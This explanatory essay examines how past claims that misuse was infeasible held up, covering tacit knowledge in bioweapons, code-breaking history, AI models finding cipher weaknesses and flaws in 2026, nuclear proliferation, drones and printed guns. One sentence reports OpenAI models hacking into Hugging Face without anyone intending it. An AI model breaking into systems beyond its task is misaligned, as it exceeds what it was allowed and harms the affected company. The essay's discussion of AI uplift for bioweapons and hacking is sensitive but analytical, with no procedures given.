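People can benefit from a skill they don't have by paying someone who has it. At a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held, synthetic biologists pointed out that aircraft makers use standard parts, yet members of the public can't build an airliner. But people can still travel by air by buying a ticket. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in AI models, rests partly on a similar idea, that outsourcing, automation and community laboratories may remove practical obstacles that protect us now, so it is worth knowing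 what the models could teach. A client still has to know what to order and how to tell whether the result is any good.

Video conveys some kinds of tacit knowledge much better than others. A photograph of the Quebec laser would have shown where the capacitor went. For this reason, the Journal of Visualized Experiments has published films of laboratory procedures since 2006. But a film can't correct a viewer's grip or pass on what a team knows collectively, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that watching a task is very different from doing it. Still, a learner who can see what success looks like can practise alone more usefully, which is how many people learn to juggle or play the guitar.

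Machines may also take over some of the judgement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example of a skill that nobody can put into words is seeing that cells in a dish "look happy". When her interviewer asked about a device that could check the dish for healthy cells, she doubted that anyone could build this kind of knowledge into a machine. The robot that Chan and colleagues describe grew cells about as well as people did, using AI that interprets images and can detect errors in its own procedure. It works on routine cultures in a well-equipped laboratory, but it performs a task that she expected to need a human.

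### Are tacit barriers overstated?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) is the most direct attack on the argument from tacit knowledge. It argues that safety assessments of AI models are falsely reassuring because they assume that making a biological weapon depends on skills nobody can put into words.

Brent and McKelvey examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but managed the complex chemistry needed to make the explosives for his 2011 attack. They also reviewed past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses and concluded that text can convey such work. They used both to draw up a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that all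 three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they called for better tests of AI models but added that it might already be too late for these to help much.

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes master a hard technical task alone. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and we don't know how many others tried and failed. He also worked in chemistry, where, according to Danzig, written instructions help more than they do in biology. His manifesto also recommended anthrax, and Bleek reports no evidence that he obtained it, though he may never have tried.

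The test of the AI models has a different limitation. Brent and McKelvey checked whether the instructions were correct but had no beginners follow them, and the argument from tacit knowledge is that people can fail even with correct instructions. Chan and colleagues present Brent and McKelvey's paper as a response to a laboratory trial with beginners, but the paper came out before the trial's results.

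Even without either piece of evidence, Brent and McKelvey have a point. If much of what people call tacit is weak tacit knowledge, a chatbot can convey more of it than a scientific paper can, because the user can ask about what the paper left out. Harvard's Belfer Center also expects AI tools to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to gain.

In a Georgetown article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes arguments of this kind. She argues that defining tacit knowledge as tips someone could write down leaves out physical skill and what teams know. She adds that a novice can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions describe what worked in one place, so the user has to adapt them to different water, equipment, supplies and colleagues. Most assessments, she says, cover only the first stage of making a weapon, which is producing an organism.

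Her best illustration comes from the scientists in New York who made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, whom her colleague Kathleen Vogel interviewed. One preparatory step was so delicate that some members of the laboratory did it better than others, although the published account didn't mention the difficulty. A young Belgian researcher spent about a year there and learned to do it, but could not repeat it back in Belgium. The scientists thought the water might have been different, but they did not know.

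This is strong evidence that local conditions matter, since he had the instructions, the training and a proven success, but weaker evidence that AI can't help with them. An experienced adviser would suggest that the water might be the problem, and AI models now do well at such questions. In a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting that Chan and colleagues cite, the best model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own areas. The user must still notice the symptoms, describe them correctly and carry out the remedy. The two sides therefore disagree most about how much of the missing skill is diagnosis, which a good adviser can supply from a distance, and how much is manual skill or knowledge spread across a team.

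### When a skill stops being tacit

Collins's study suggests how to tell when a technology no longer depends on tacit knowledge. For the laser he studied, evidence of this would have been laboratories getting it working from documents alone, without ever having met a successful builder. Several independent successes, in laboratories with different equipment, would be convincing, but a single one might be due to exceptional talent or luck.

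An experiment could put a number on this. Suppose researchers give beginners the same harmless task and the same time. Let b be the success rate of those who get no help, w the rate with written or AI help, and t the rate with a skilled teacher in the room. Then

share of the teacher's benefit that words supply = (w − b) / (t − b).

If 5% of beginners succeed without help, 15% with a chatbot and 60% with a teacher, the chatbot provides 18% of the improvement that the teacher does, and most of the skill is still tacit. If 55% succeed with the chatbot, the share is 91%. Researchers need the teacher group to work out why beginners with a chatbot fail, because the missing skill may be tacit or the task may simply take longer than the experiment allowed. If beginners with a teacher also fail in that time, researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

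Other signs are easier to check. Laboratories stop sending people abroad to learn a technique, results stop depending on who did the work, and employers stop asking for experience with it. Chan and colleagues describe an early sign of this kind, in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with an AI system that planned the experiments. These researchers already had some laboratory training, so the result is weak evidence of what complete beginners could do.

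A skill that is still hard to write down can also stop mattering, as steering by the stars largely did once ships had satellite navigation. Someone relying on a claim that a misuse takes rare skill should therefore watch both for people learning the skill without a teacher and for people getting the result without the skill.

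## The record in code-breaking and hacking

Lack of skill is a weaker barrier in computing than in laboratory work, and people can test claims about computer security openly and often legally. The history of code-breaking and hacking therefore includes many statements, with known dates, that something could not be done, and in many cases somebody later did it. The best-known statements are a biased sample, as Clarke's examples were, but they show what the speakers overlooked.

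### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977, Scientific American printed a coded message from the inventors of RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product is very slow. The number protecting this message had 129 digits and became known as RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 to the first person to decode the message and wrote that "the message will never be recovered".

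One of them, Ronald Rivest, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years. He assumed the best method then known and a computer that could multiply such numbers a billion times per second. A year earlier, the mathematician Richard Guy had written that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of about 80 digits before the century ended. By 1991, researchers had factored a hard 100-digit number, according to Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology*.

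Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored RSA-129 in April 1994, almost 17 years after the challenge. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (the title is the decoded message) explains how they did it and how much of the gain in speed came from better methods. The computer Rivest imagined for his estimate would have been barely possible to build even in 1994. On that machine, a factoring method invented since 1977 would have had a fair chance of finishing in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated. The method the team used might have taken less than a day.

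On one workstation of the time, the team's method would have taken about 120 years. About 600 volunteers lent spare time on more than 1,600 machines, and several massively parallel computers did another fifth of the work. The main computation took less than 220 days, so pooling computers made it roughly 200 times faster. This speed-up was essential, but far smaller than the gain from better mathematics. The volunteers only had to run software that experts had written.

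Rivest could not remember how he reached his figure. Atkins and colleagues suspected that he had miscounted a zero and meant 4 quadrillion years, but a tenfold error hardly matters in an estimate that was wrong by a factor of more than 10^17. Like Rutherford's remark about moonshine, the estimate was reasonable for the methods Rivest knew, but the word "never" extended it to methods that nobody had invented yet. After this experience, Atkins and colleagues thought it better not to make a firm prediction about the somewhat larger numbers that many people were then using.

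### The wrong computer

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in the 1970s, had about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Everyone agreed that a computer could break it by trying every key, but they disagreed about how much that would cost.

In June 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told a committee of the US House of Representatives that thousands of computers working for four months might decrypt one message, which would be no help in a kidnapping. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was "no brute force solution for law enforcement". He noted that volunteers had just needed 78,000 computers and 96 days to break one message encrypted with DES, which uses 56-bit keys, and said the same effort against a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. But a 64-bit key has only 256 times as many possibilities, so the correct figure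 was about 67 years.

The committee had been considering a bill to lift export controls on encryption. After the hearing, it replaced the bill's text with one meant to do the opposite, according to *Overview*, the opening chapter of a 1998 book by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

The officials' figures were for general-purpose computers, which are badly suited to this task. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a specialised machine that would cost about $1 million and find a key in an average of three and a half hours. EFF built a smaller one for about $200,000, and in July 1998 it solved a public DES challenge in 56 hours (EFF 1998). That was 13 months after Freeh and Crowell testified, and five weeks after Robert Litt of the Justice Department had again denied that the FBI could crack DES.

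The barrier was cost, which had already fallen a long way by the time the officials spoke. EFF wrote that there was "nothing revolutionary" in its machine and that similar ones could have been built ten years earlier, though they would have been slower or more expensive. It accused the officials of lying or incompetence. EFF was campaigning against the export controls and had reasons to embarrass the government, but its motives don't change the fact that the machine worked.

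Freeh was right that the machine could not have given the FBI the immediate access he wanted, since it took 4.5 days on average to find a key, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. The magazine also noted that predictions from the 1970s onwards about the falling cost of such a machine had been "dead-on". Forecasters could follow the price of chips, but nobody in 1977 could have followed factoring methods that did not yet exist.

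### "Practically unlikely"

In December 2009 the German security researcher Karsten Nohl announced that he and others could break the encryption on GSM, the mobile phone system that connected more than four billion devices. Claire Cranton, a spokeswoman for the GSM Association, the industry's trade body, replied that this was "theoretically possible but practically unlikely". She added that nobody else had broken the code since its adoption (Techdirt, 2009).

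In a longer statement, the GSMA called the research "a long way from being a practical attack". An eavesdropper would first have to pick the right call out of the radio traffic and record it. The association suspected the researchers had underestimated how complex this was. It added that intellectual property rights covered the knowledge needed for the software, that phone companies could change their settings to make interception harder, and that intercepting calls was a crime in most countries.

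The first reason was serious, because breaking the code is only one step in listening to a call. Patents and criminal law are much better at stopping honest companies than spies or criminals. Cranton's remark that nobody else had broken the code was also weak evidence, since an intelligence service that had done so would have kept quiet. According to Dark Reading's *Hacker Breaks GSM Mobile Phone Code*, the equipment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars before Nohl's work, which mostly limited such attacks to government agencies. Nohl put the new cost at about $30,000. Within a year, he reported in *Attacking phone privacy* (2010) breaking the encryption in seconds with ordinary computer parts.

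### Making the theoretical practical

Software companies also used to call flaws theoretical. L0pht, a Boston hacker group, printed its slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992," under a remark it attributed to Microsoft: "That vulnerability is completely theoretical." Jericho (2017), in *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, asked former members about the remark. They confirmed that it came from Microsoft but were not certain which flaw it was about.

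The magazine article *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, April 1997) records a similar exchange. L0pht had published a program that cracked passwords on Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses, but only for users who already had administrator access. The group said its next version would remove that requirement. Mike Nash, Microsoft's marketing director for the product, called this "a pretty significant claim that's unsubstantiated".

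Nash was right that L0pht had not yet shown it. Three months later L0pht (1997) released a free version that recovered passwords from network traffic instead of from the protected file. The group also mocked a magazine article that, by the group's account, had said the passwords would take about 5,000 years to break. In April, L0pht had put the time at three days on an ordinary PC. The tool removed skill as a barrier, because users no longer had to understand the flaw to exploit it.

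Vendors have probably been right about many other flaws that nobody ever managed to exploit. Hackers sometimes exaggerate, or at least make claims that nobody can check. L0pht's members told US senators that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, according to *LOpht in Transition*, and nobody has tested that claim.

### From a cable to a phone network

In July 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, American security researchers, showed that they could steer and brake a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape from a laptop in the back seat. Toyota's spokesman told the BBC that the company did not consider this "hacking", because someone had to connect a device inside the car. He said Toyota had effective firewalls against remote attacks and that "our systems are robust and secure". Ford said the attack was not performed "remotely over-the-air" and would not put customers at risk "on any mass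 level".

The BBC's *Car hackers use laptop to control standard car* pointed out that researchers at two American universities had already controlled a car remotely in 2010. Miller and Valasek said they had used a cable because others had already proved that a hacker could get in from outside, and they wanted to know how much damage was possible afterwards. The carmakers had wrongly assumed that an attacker would need a cable too.

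In July 2015 the pair took control of a moving Jeep remotely. They cut its transmission and later its brakes, and it ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The chronology FCA US (2015) gave the American road safety regulator shows that an outside tester had found the flaw in January 2014. The company began fixing new cars in July 2014 but did not release the update for cars already on the road until July 2015.

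The Jeep demonstration did not refute Toyota's and Ford's claims about their own firewalls, since it involved another company's car. Fiat Chrysler also had grounds for saying, in FCA US's *Unhacking the hack* (2015), that hacking a vehicle "is not easy", because two experts had needed months and the company knew of no case outside research. Two years earlier, the security expert Alan Woodward had told the BBC that criminals would soon start holding cars to ransom. The phone network that carried the attack blocked that route within two days of the story's publication, without anyone having to visit a garage.

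So the claim that nobody could attack a car remotely was false, but as far as anyone knew, ordinary people still could not do it. L0pht gave away its password-cracking program, while Miller and Valasek's work did not give the public a simple tool for crashing Jeeps.

### Ciphers that have held

Some security claims in this field have lasted, and the one for the one-time pad is the most likely to last forever because Shannon proved the pad secure. His proof assumes that people use the pad correctly. The Soviet Union did not, which allowed American code-breakers to read some of its messages in the Venona project. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier (1999) wrote that he had broken many one-time pad systems, always by attacking the way people used them. He explained that an attacker who faces a valid proof goes after its assumptions.

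The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001, has no such proof. It came out of a public contest in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. By June 1999 they had broken four of the 15 candidates, one during the question session after its designers presented it. Since then AES has been one of the world's most valuable targets, and nobody has published a practical way to break the full cipher. In terms of the first section's formula for negative evidence, this search had a good chance of finding a flaw if there was one.

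AES is also far harder to break by trying every key, which is how EFF broke DES. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, which gives 2^72 times as many possibilities as DES. A machine a billion times faster than EFF's would still need about 58 billion years on average to find a key. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, it will take 72 doublings, or 144 years, before finding an AES key costs as little as finding a DES key did. The claim that AES is secure therefore depends almost entirely on nobody finding a mathematical shortcut.

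RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects much online finance, uses a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes an earlier record, and by 2020 researchers had factored a 250-digit number. RSA-2048 would take about 10^26 times as much work as RSA-129 according to the formula that Atkins and colleagues used for the 1994 method, but only about 10^17 times as much according to the corresponding formula for the method that replaced it. One improvement in technique shrank the gap about a billionfold, which makes the margin for RSA-2048 less dependable than the margin for AES, though both are huge. A large enough quantum computer could eliminate the RSA-2048 margin.

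The claims that failed quickly depended on what attackers happened to have, such as ordinary computers, a certain budget, a cable, or a program that required an administrator's password. The claims that have lasted depend on a proof, or on a very large safety margin that has survived decades of serious attempts to find a shortcut.

A strong cipher may not keep a message safe. Schneier (1997) observed in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* that people rarely break practical cryptography through the mathematics, because other parts of a system are much easier to attack. A company may well be right that nobody can break AES, even if anyone could steal its files by guessing a password.

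### Language models as code-breakers

For most of this history, finding a new weakness took a human expert, and such experts were scarce. Language models had seemed unable to match them in cryptography, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted in 2026. But in July of that year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two research advances made with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

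Claude found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. It finished the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. It also made an existing attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 1,000 times faster. That attack works on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, while full AES with 128-bit keys uses ten. These results disproved the claim that language models could not contribute to breaking ciphers. Neither affected any system in use, so the claim that nobody can break AES still stands.

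Some of these results are easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see that it worked within hours. An attack that is faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to run needs a proof, and experts must check that the proof is about the right statement. Green also wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was just then choosing replacements for its older ciphers.

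Models have advanced at least as far in finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software, as shown by the working attacks on Firefox and the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview helped find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 without anyone intending it, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first.

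The existence of such abilities did not establish whether criminals would use them to cause widespread harm. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included sellers of AI models and of defences against such attacks.

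An early test came in October, with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws had already leaked, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget.

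By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. The break-ins show that the flaws could be exploited in practice. The lack of reported mass exploitation is harder to interpret, because five days is a short time, a careful intruder leaves few signs, and the emergency measures may have prevented attacks. Still, public knowledge of a dangerous flaw in software that most websites use did not lead to an immediate disaster, even though capable models were widely available.

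### Weaknesses that "have always existed"

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", the companies wrote, but "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They had told the US government. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said these standards do not share the weaknesses.

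*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods. The recommended remedy suggests that the flaws affect the family of ciphers that includes RSA, because post-quantum standards replace those ciphers. The Financial Times, as relayed by the news site Bloomingbit, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Until the details are published, nobody outside a small group can tell how much security margin any particular cipher has left.

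The assurance that there is no immediate threat is itself a claim that misuse is infeasible, and the public has to take it largely on trust. It doesn't specify which attackers the companies had in mind, how much computing power those attackers might have or how long "immediate" lasts. Both companies also have customers and investors to reassure. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record.

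The companies' own plans better show how long they are prepared to rely on the old ciphers. They had expected to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. Two teams had found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could probably do the same, and keeping the methods secret may only delay others.

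Even a correct assurance that a cipher is too hard to break today is not enough for some information. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it when someone finds a way. If the message has to stay secret for ten years, its sender needs to know whether anyone will be able to break the cipher in that time.

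## The record in weapons and biology

Making a bomb or a virus takes physical materials as well as information, so claims that it is too hard for ordinary people should stay true longer than similar claims about computing. Some have stayed true for decades, but others stopped being true within a few years.

### How long the Soviet Union would need

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three estimates in the autumn of 1945 of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares them. In September Groves told the War Department about ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". They tested a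 bomb on 29 August 1949, three years and nine months after the November estimate.

Groves had more doubts about Soviet industry than about Soviet physics. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes the advice he had collected from American manufacturers. An official at DuPont, which had built an ammonia plant in Moscow, said the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like the one that made material for the American bombs. For particular plants, the president of DuPont estimated at least four or five years, the president of Westinghouse at least three, and a vice president of Union Carbide at least ten. Groves's public estimates were closest to Union Carbide's. In June 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan.

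The obstacles Groves named were real. According to Gordin, the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet bomb project more than anything else. But Groves was judging what a ruined country could do in normal circumstances, and Stalin was willing to sacrifice the civilian economy and strip factories from occupied Europe. Groves also seems to have left Soviet spies out of his estimates, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did.

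Some forecasts were closer. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted a Soviet bomb in five years, or 1951. In October 1946, US intelligence predicted the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, in an estimate quoted in *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The early end of that range was only months late, but analysts came to treat mid-1953 as the most likely date. According to Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), they repeated that date in a report issued five days before the Soviet test.

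Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Hinds found the reverse with mobile phones, where experts forgot how hard the early stages had been. Groves had just spent three years on the industrial problems and had no time to forget them. Gordin also notes that "five years" remained a popular answer from 1945 to 1948, partly because people rarely said whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a weapon that could reach America. Without a start date or a clear outcome, they could keep repeating the figure without noticing that less time remained.

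### The Nth Country Experiment

Many physicists thought that designing a nuclear bomb was the easy part of building one. In spring 1964, Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began a secret test of this idea called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

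The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon for an imaginary small country. It had to be powerful enough that a few would change the country's foreign relations. They could use only unclassified literature, but they had the laboratory's computers for their calculations. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with a facial expression. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

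The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took three. The team chose the harder of two known designs, partly because it was a more appealing problem, and might have finished sooner with the other. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. After a hypothetical test in April 1967, the official verdict was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

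The physicists had no nuclear material and built nothing. Their report assumed that the country already had explosives plants and workshops. It estimated that facilities to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, need several hundred staff, and cost $10 million a year to run. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, objects that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material and assembling the device without getting killed.

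The team was not ordinary either. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team also reported possible security leaks at the laboratory, so it may not have been fully isolated.

Even for people like them, one success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. By the 95% standard used earlier for runs of failures, it rules out only success rates below 5%. The experiment did weaken the belief, common after the war, that other countries would need to learn a secret to build the bomb. Selden later said that a terrorist group could "certainly" make one if it was very skilled and had a lot of resources, conditions that most groups don't meet.

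### Viruses made from chemicals

In July 2002, Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without using a sample of the natural virus, after about three years of work. Some scientists dismissed the work as a stunt because specialists already knew it was possible in principle, so it is a poor example of experts being wrong. But it did undermine the common assumption that nobody can get a virus again once the disease has been eradicated and laboratories have destroyed their samples.

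Scientists who commented at the time offered some reassurance about smallpox, because poxviruses, the family it belongs to, are much larger than poliovirus and seemed too hard to synthesize. In 2016 a Canadian team told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee that it had synthesized horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Berger (2024), in *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, reports that the team said the work had taken six months and only $100,000. The public learned of the synthesis in 2017.

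The WHO committee judged that the work had not required exceptional biochemical knowledge or skill, much money or much time. The team, however, stressed in its own 2018 paper that the task was still difficult and called for advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people can use. The team's leader, David Evans, had studied poxviruses for decades.

The two judgements differ less than they seem to. A committee of specialists probably meant that the skill was not exceptional for a virologist, and even if that is accurate, it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. The $100,000 is what the project cost a group that already had a laboratory and trained people, both of which a newcomer would have to acquire. Critics of the decision to publish argued that the paper would help other scientists by explaining how the team had dealt with its difficulties. If so, it turned some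 weak tacit knowledge into written knowledge, and the people best placed to use it were other specialists.

The two projects therefore made control over samples of the virus a weaker barrier for people who already had the necessary skill, though neither project harmed anybody.

### Hobby drones and printed guns

In September 2011 the FBI arrested a man from near Boston who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with model aircraft carrying explosives. Counterterrorism experts and hobbyists told the Associated Press that model aircraft could hardly do damage on that scale, because they were too small to carry much and too tricky to fly.

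The second reason soon stopped being true. By 2013 shops were selling drones that steadied themselves in the air, so beginners could fly them with little practice. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Within months the group was regularly dropping small bombs on Iraqi troops from commercial drones. Both armies in Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers.

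The first reason has held up better, since a small drone still carries little and nobody has destroyed a building like the Capitol with one. But a small load can kill people if the pilot is accurate, and an armed group can send many drones. Islamic State also had territory, workshops and recruits, which a lone attacker flying the same drone does not have.

In May 2013 the American law student Cody Wilson released files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The files were downloaded about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told him to remove them. Many commentators thought the gun was impractical. It fired one shot at a time and could burst, the printer Wilson used cost thousands of dollars, and most American criminals could get an ordinary gun more easily.

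These were fair criticisms of the 2013 pistol, but printers became much cheaper and hobbyists kept improving the designs. By 2022 rebels in Myanmar were carrying printed semi-automatic guns. After the killing of an insurance executive in New York in December 2024, police said the man they arrested had a partly printed pistol. The point about ordinary guns still holds in the United States, but it is weaker in countries where ordinary guns are hard to get.

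Drones and printed guns are the clearest cases here of untrained people gaining an ability that experts had played down. In both cases, a consumer product took over much of the skilled work, and no government controlled an essential ingredient.

### Too many nuclear states

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. A 1960 study by the National Planning Association, an American research body, named 12 countries that could produce a few weapons within five years. Only three of them, France, China and India, built any. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s, but there were about seven when the decade ended. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there might be up to 32 by 1995. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts nine at the start of 2026.

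Early forecasters were roughly right about which countries could build an atomic bomb, but they overestimated how many would choose to. Yusuf says they paid too much attention to technology and too little to what governments wanted. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey said that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Canada, Sweden and others then chose not to make them, many because they trusted American protection or preferred to avoid the cost and danger.

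The same forecasts also erred in the other direction. In 1957 US intelligence thought China would not start a weapons programme for more than a decade and would then advance slowly because of its technical limits. China tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet help, which the analysts believed had only just begun, had made the work easier. Yusuf finds that outside assistance was a major factor in the spread of nuclear weapons over the long term.

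The number of nuclear-armed states could still rise. A task force at Harvard's Belfer Center warns of a growing risk that more states will acquire nuclear weapons, or at least try to.

### Attacks that have not happened

Terrorists have not set off a nuclear bomb, and nobody is known to have caused mass casualties with an engineered pathogen.

The best-known biological attacks used organisms that already existed. In 1984 a cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, none of whom died. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent them, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, even an expert with access to an excellent laboratory killed far fewer people than many attackers with guns or bombs have. Aum Shinrikyo, which had more money and people than either the Oregon cult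 or the anthrax sender, failed to make anyone ill with its biological weapons.

This record supports the view that such attacks are hard, but it may partly reflect how few people have tried, as with the decades without nuclear terrorism. It also depends on investigators recognising attacks. The Oregon authorities took about a year to learn that the food poisoning had been deliberate.

### A bet on a million casualties

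In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 on a related question. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020), Rees predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would kill or injure a million people within six months, and that those six months would begin before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack.

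Ridley quotes Rees's reasons in *Wuhan wager*. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he worried about "individual weirdos" as well as organised terrorists. Pinker argued that an unprecedented extreme event was unlikely, that few people want senseless destruction, and that plans go wrong.

Covid-19 then killed well over a million people in 2020. Rees had won the bet if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but he and Pinker had not agreed on how to decide whether it had. Pinker (2024) admits in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that the bet was "too-vague-to-settle". In 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus, under which Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus' *Health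 agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020) closed with the answer "No", so Pinker won under that rule.

Ridley, who has long argued for a laboratory origin, thinks Rees should have won. He objects that most of the agencies had expressed no view and had little reason to, so the rule tested their willingness to speak. Pinker accepts that his win does not settle the scientific question, and he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, which means he thought Rees had probably been right about what happened.

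The origin of the COVID virus is still disputed. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members of a WHO expert group write that most peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, but that important information is missing. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) attributes the virus to a laboratory.

A leak would be weak evidence about what ordinary people can do, because it would have been an accident by trained researchers at a well-equipped institute. Someone could award Rees the $400 and still think that a lone beginner has almost no chance of making a dangerous virus.

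### The cases side by side

The table gives the number of years from each claim to the event that refuted or weakened it, or to 2026 if the claim has held.

| Claim | Speaker | Reason given | Result | Years | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union needs 15 to 20 years to build a bomb | Groves, 1945 | Weak industry | Failed: test in 1949 | 4 | Cost, materials, skill |
| China will not start a weapons programme for over a decade | US intelligence, 1957 | Technical limits | Failed: test in 1964 | 7 | Skill |
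| A small country cannot design a bomb without the secret | Common belief after 1945 | American secrecy | Weakened: paper design in 1967 | About 22 | Secrecy |
| Nobody can get a virus once all samples are gone | Unstated assumption | No source left | Failed for specialists in 2002 | No clear start | Materials |
| Poxviruses are out of reach | Scientists commenting in 2002 | Much larger than poliovirus | Failed for specialists in 2016 | 14 | Skill, cost |
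| Model aircraft can hardly do large-scale damage | Experts and hobbyists, 2011 | Small loads, hard to fly | Weakened: deadly use from 2016 | 5 | Skill, physical limits |
| Printed guns are impractical | Commentators, 2013 | Unreliable, costly printers | Failed: rebels armed by 2022 | 9 | Skill, cost |
| Terrorists will almost certainly not get a nuclear bomb | Mueller, 2008 | Too many barriers | Held so far | 18 | Materials, skill, detection |
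| Synthetic biology is not making attacks easy for terrorists | Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | Tacit knowledge | No known mass-casualty attack | 12 | Skill |
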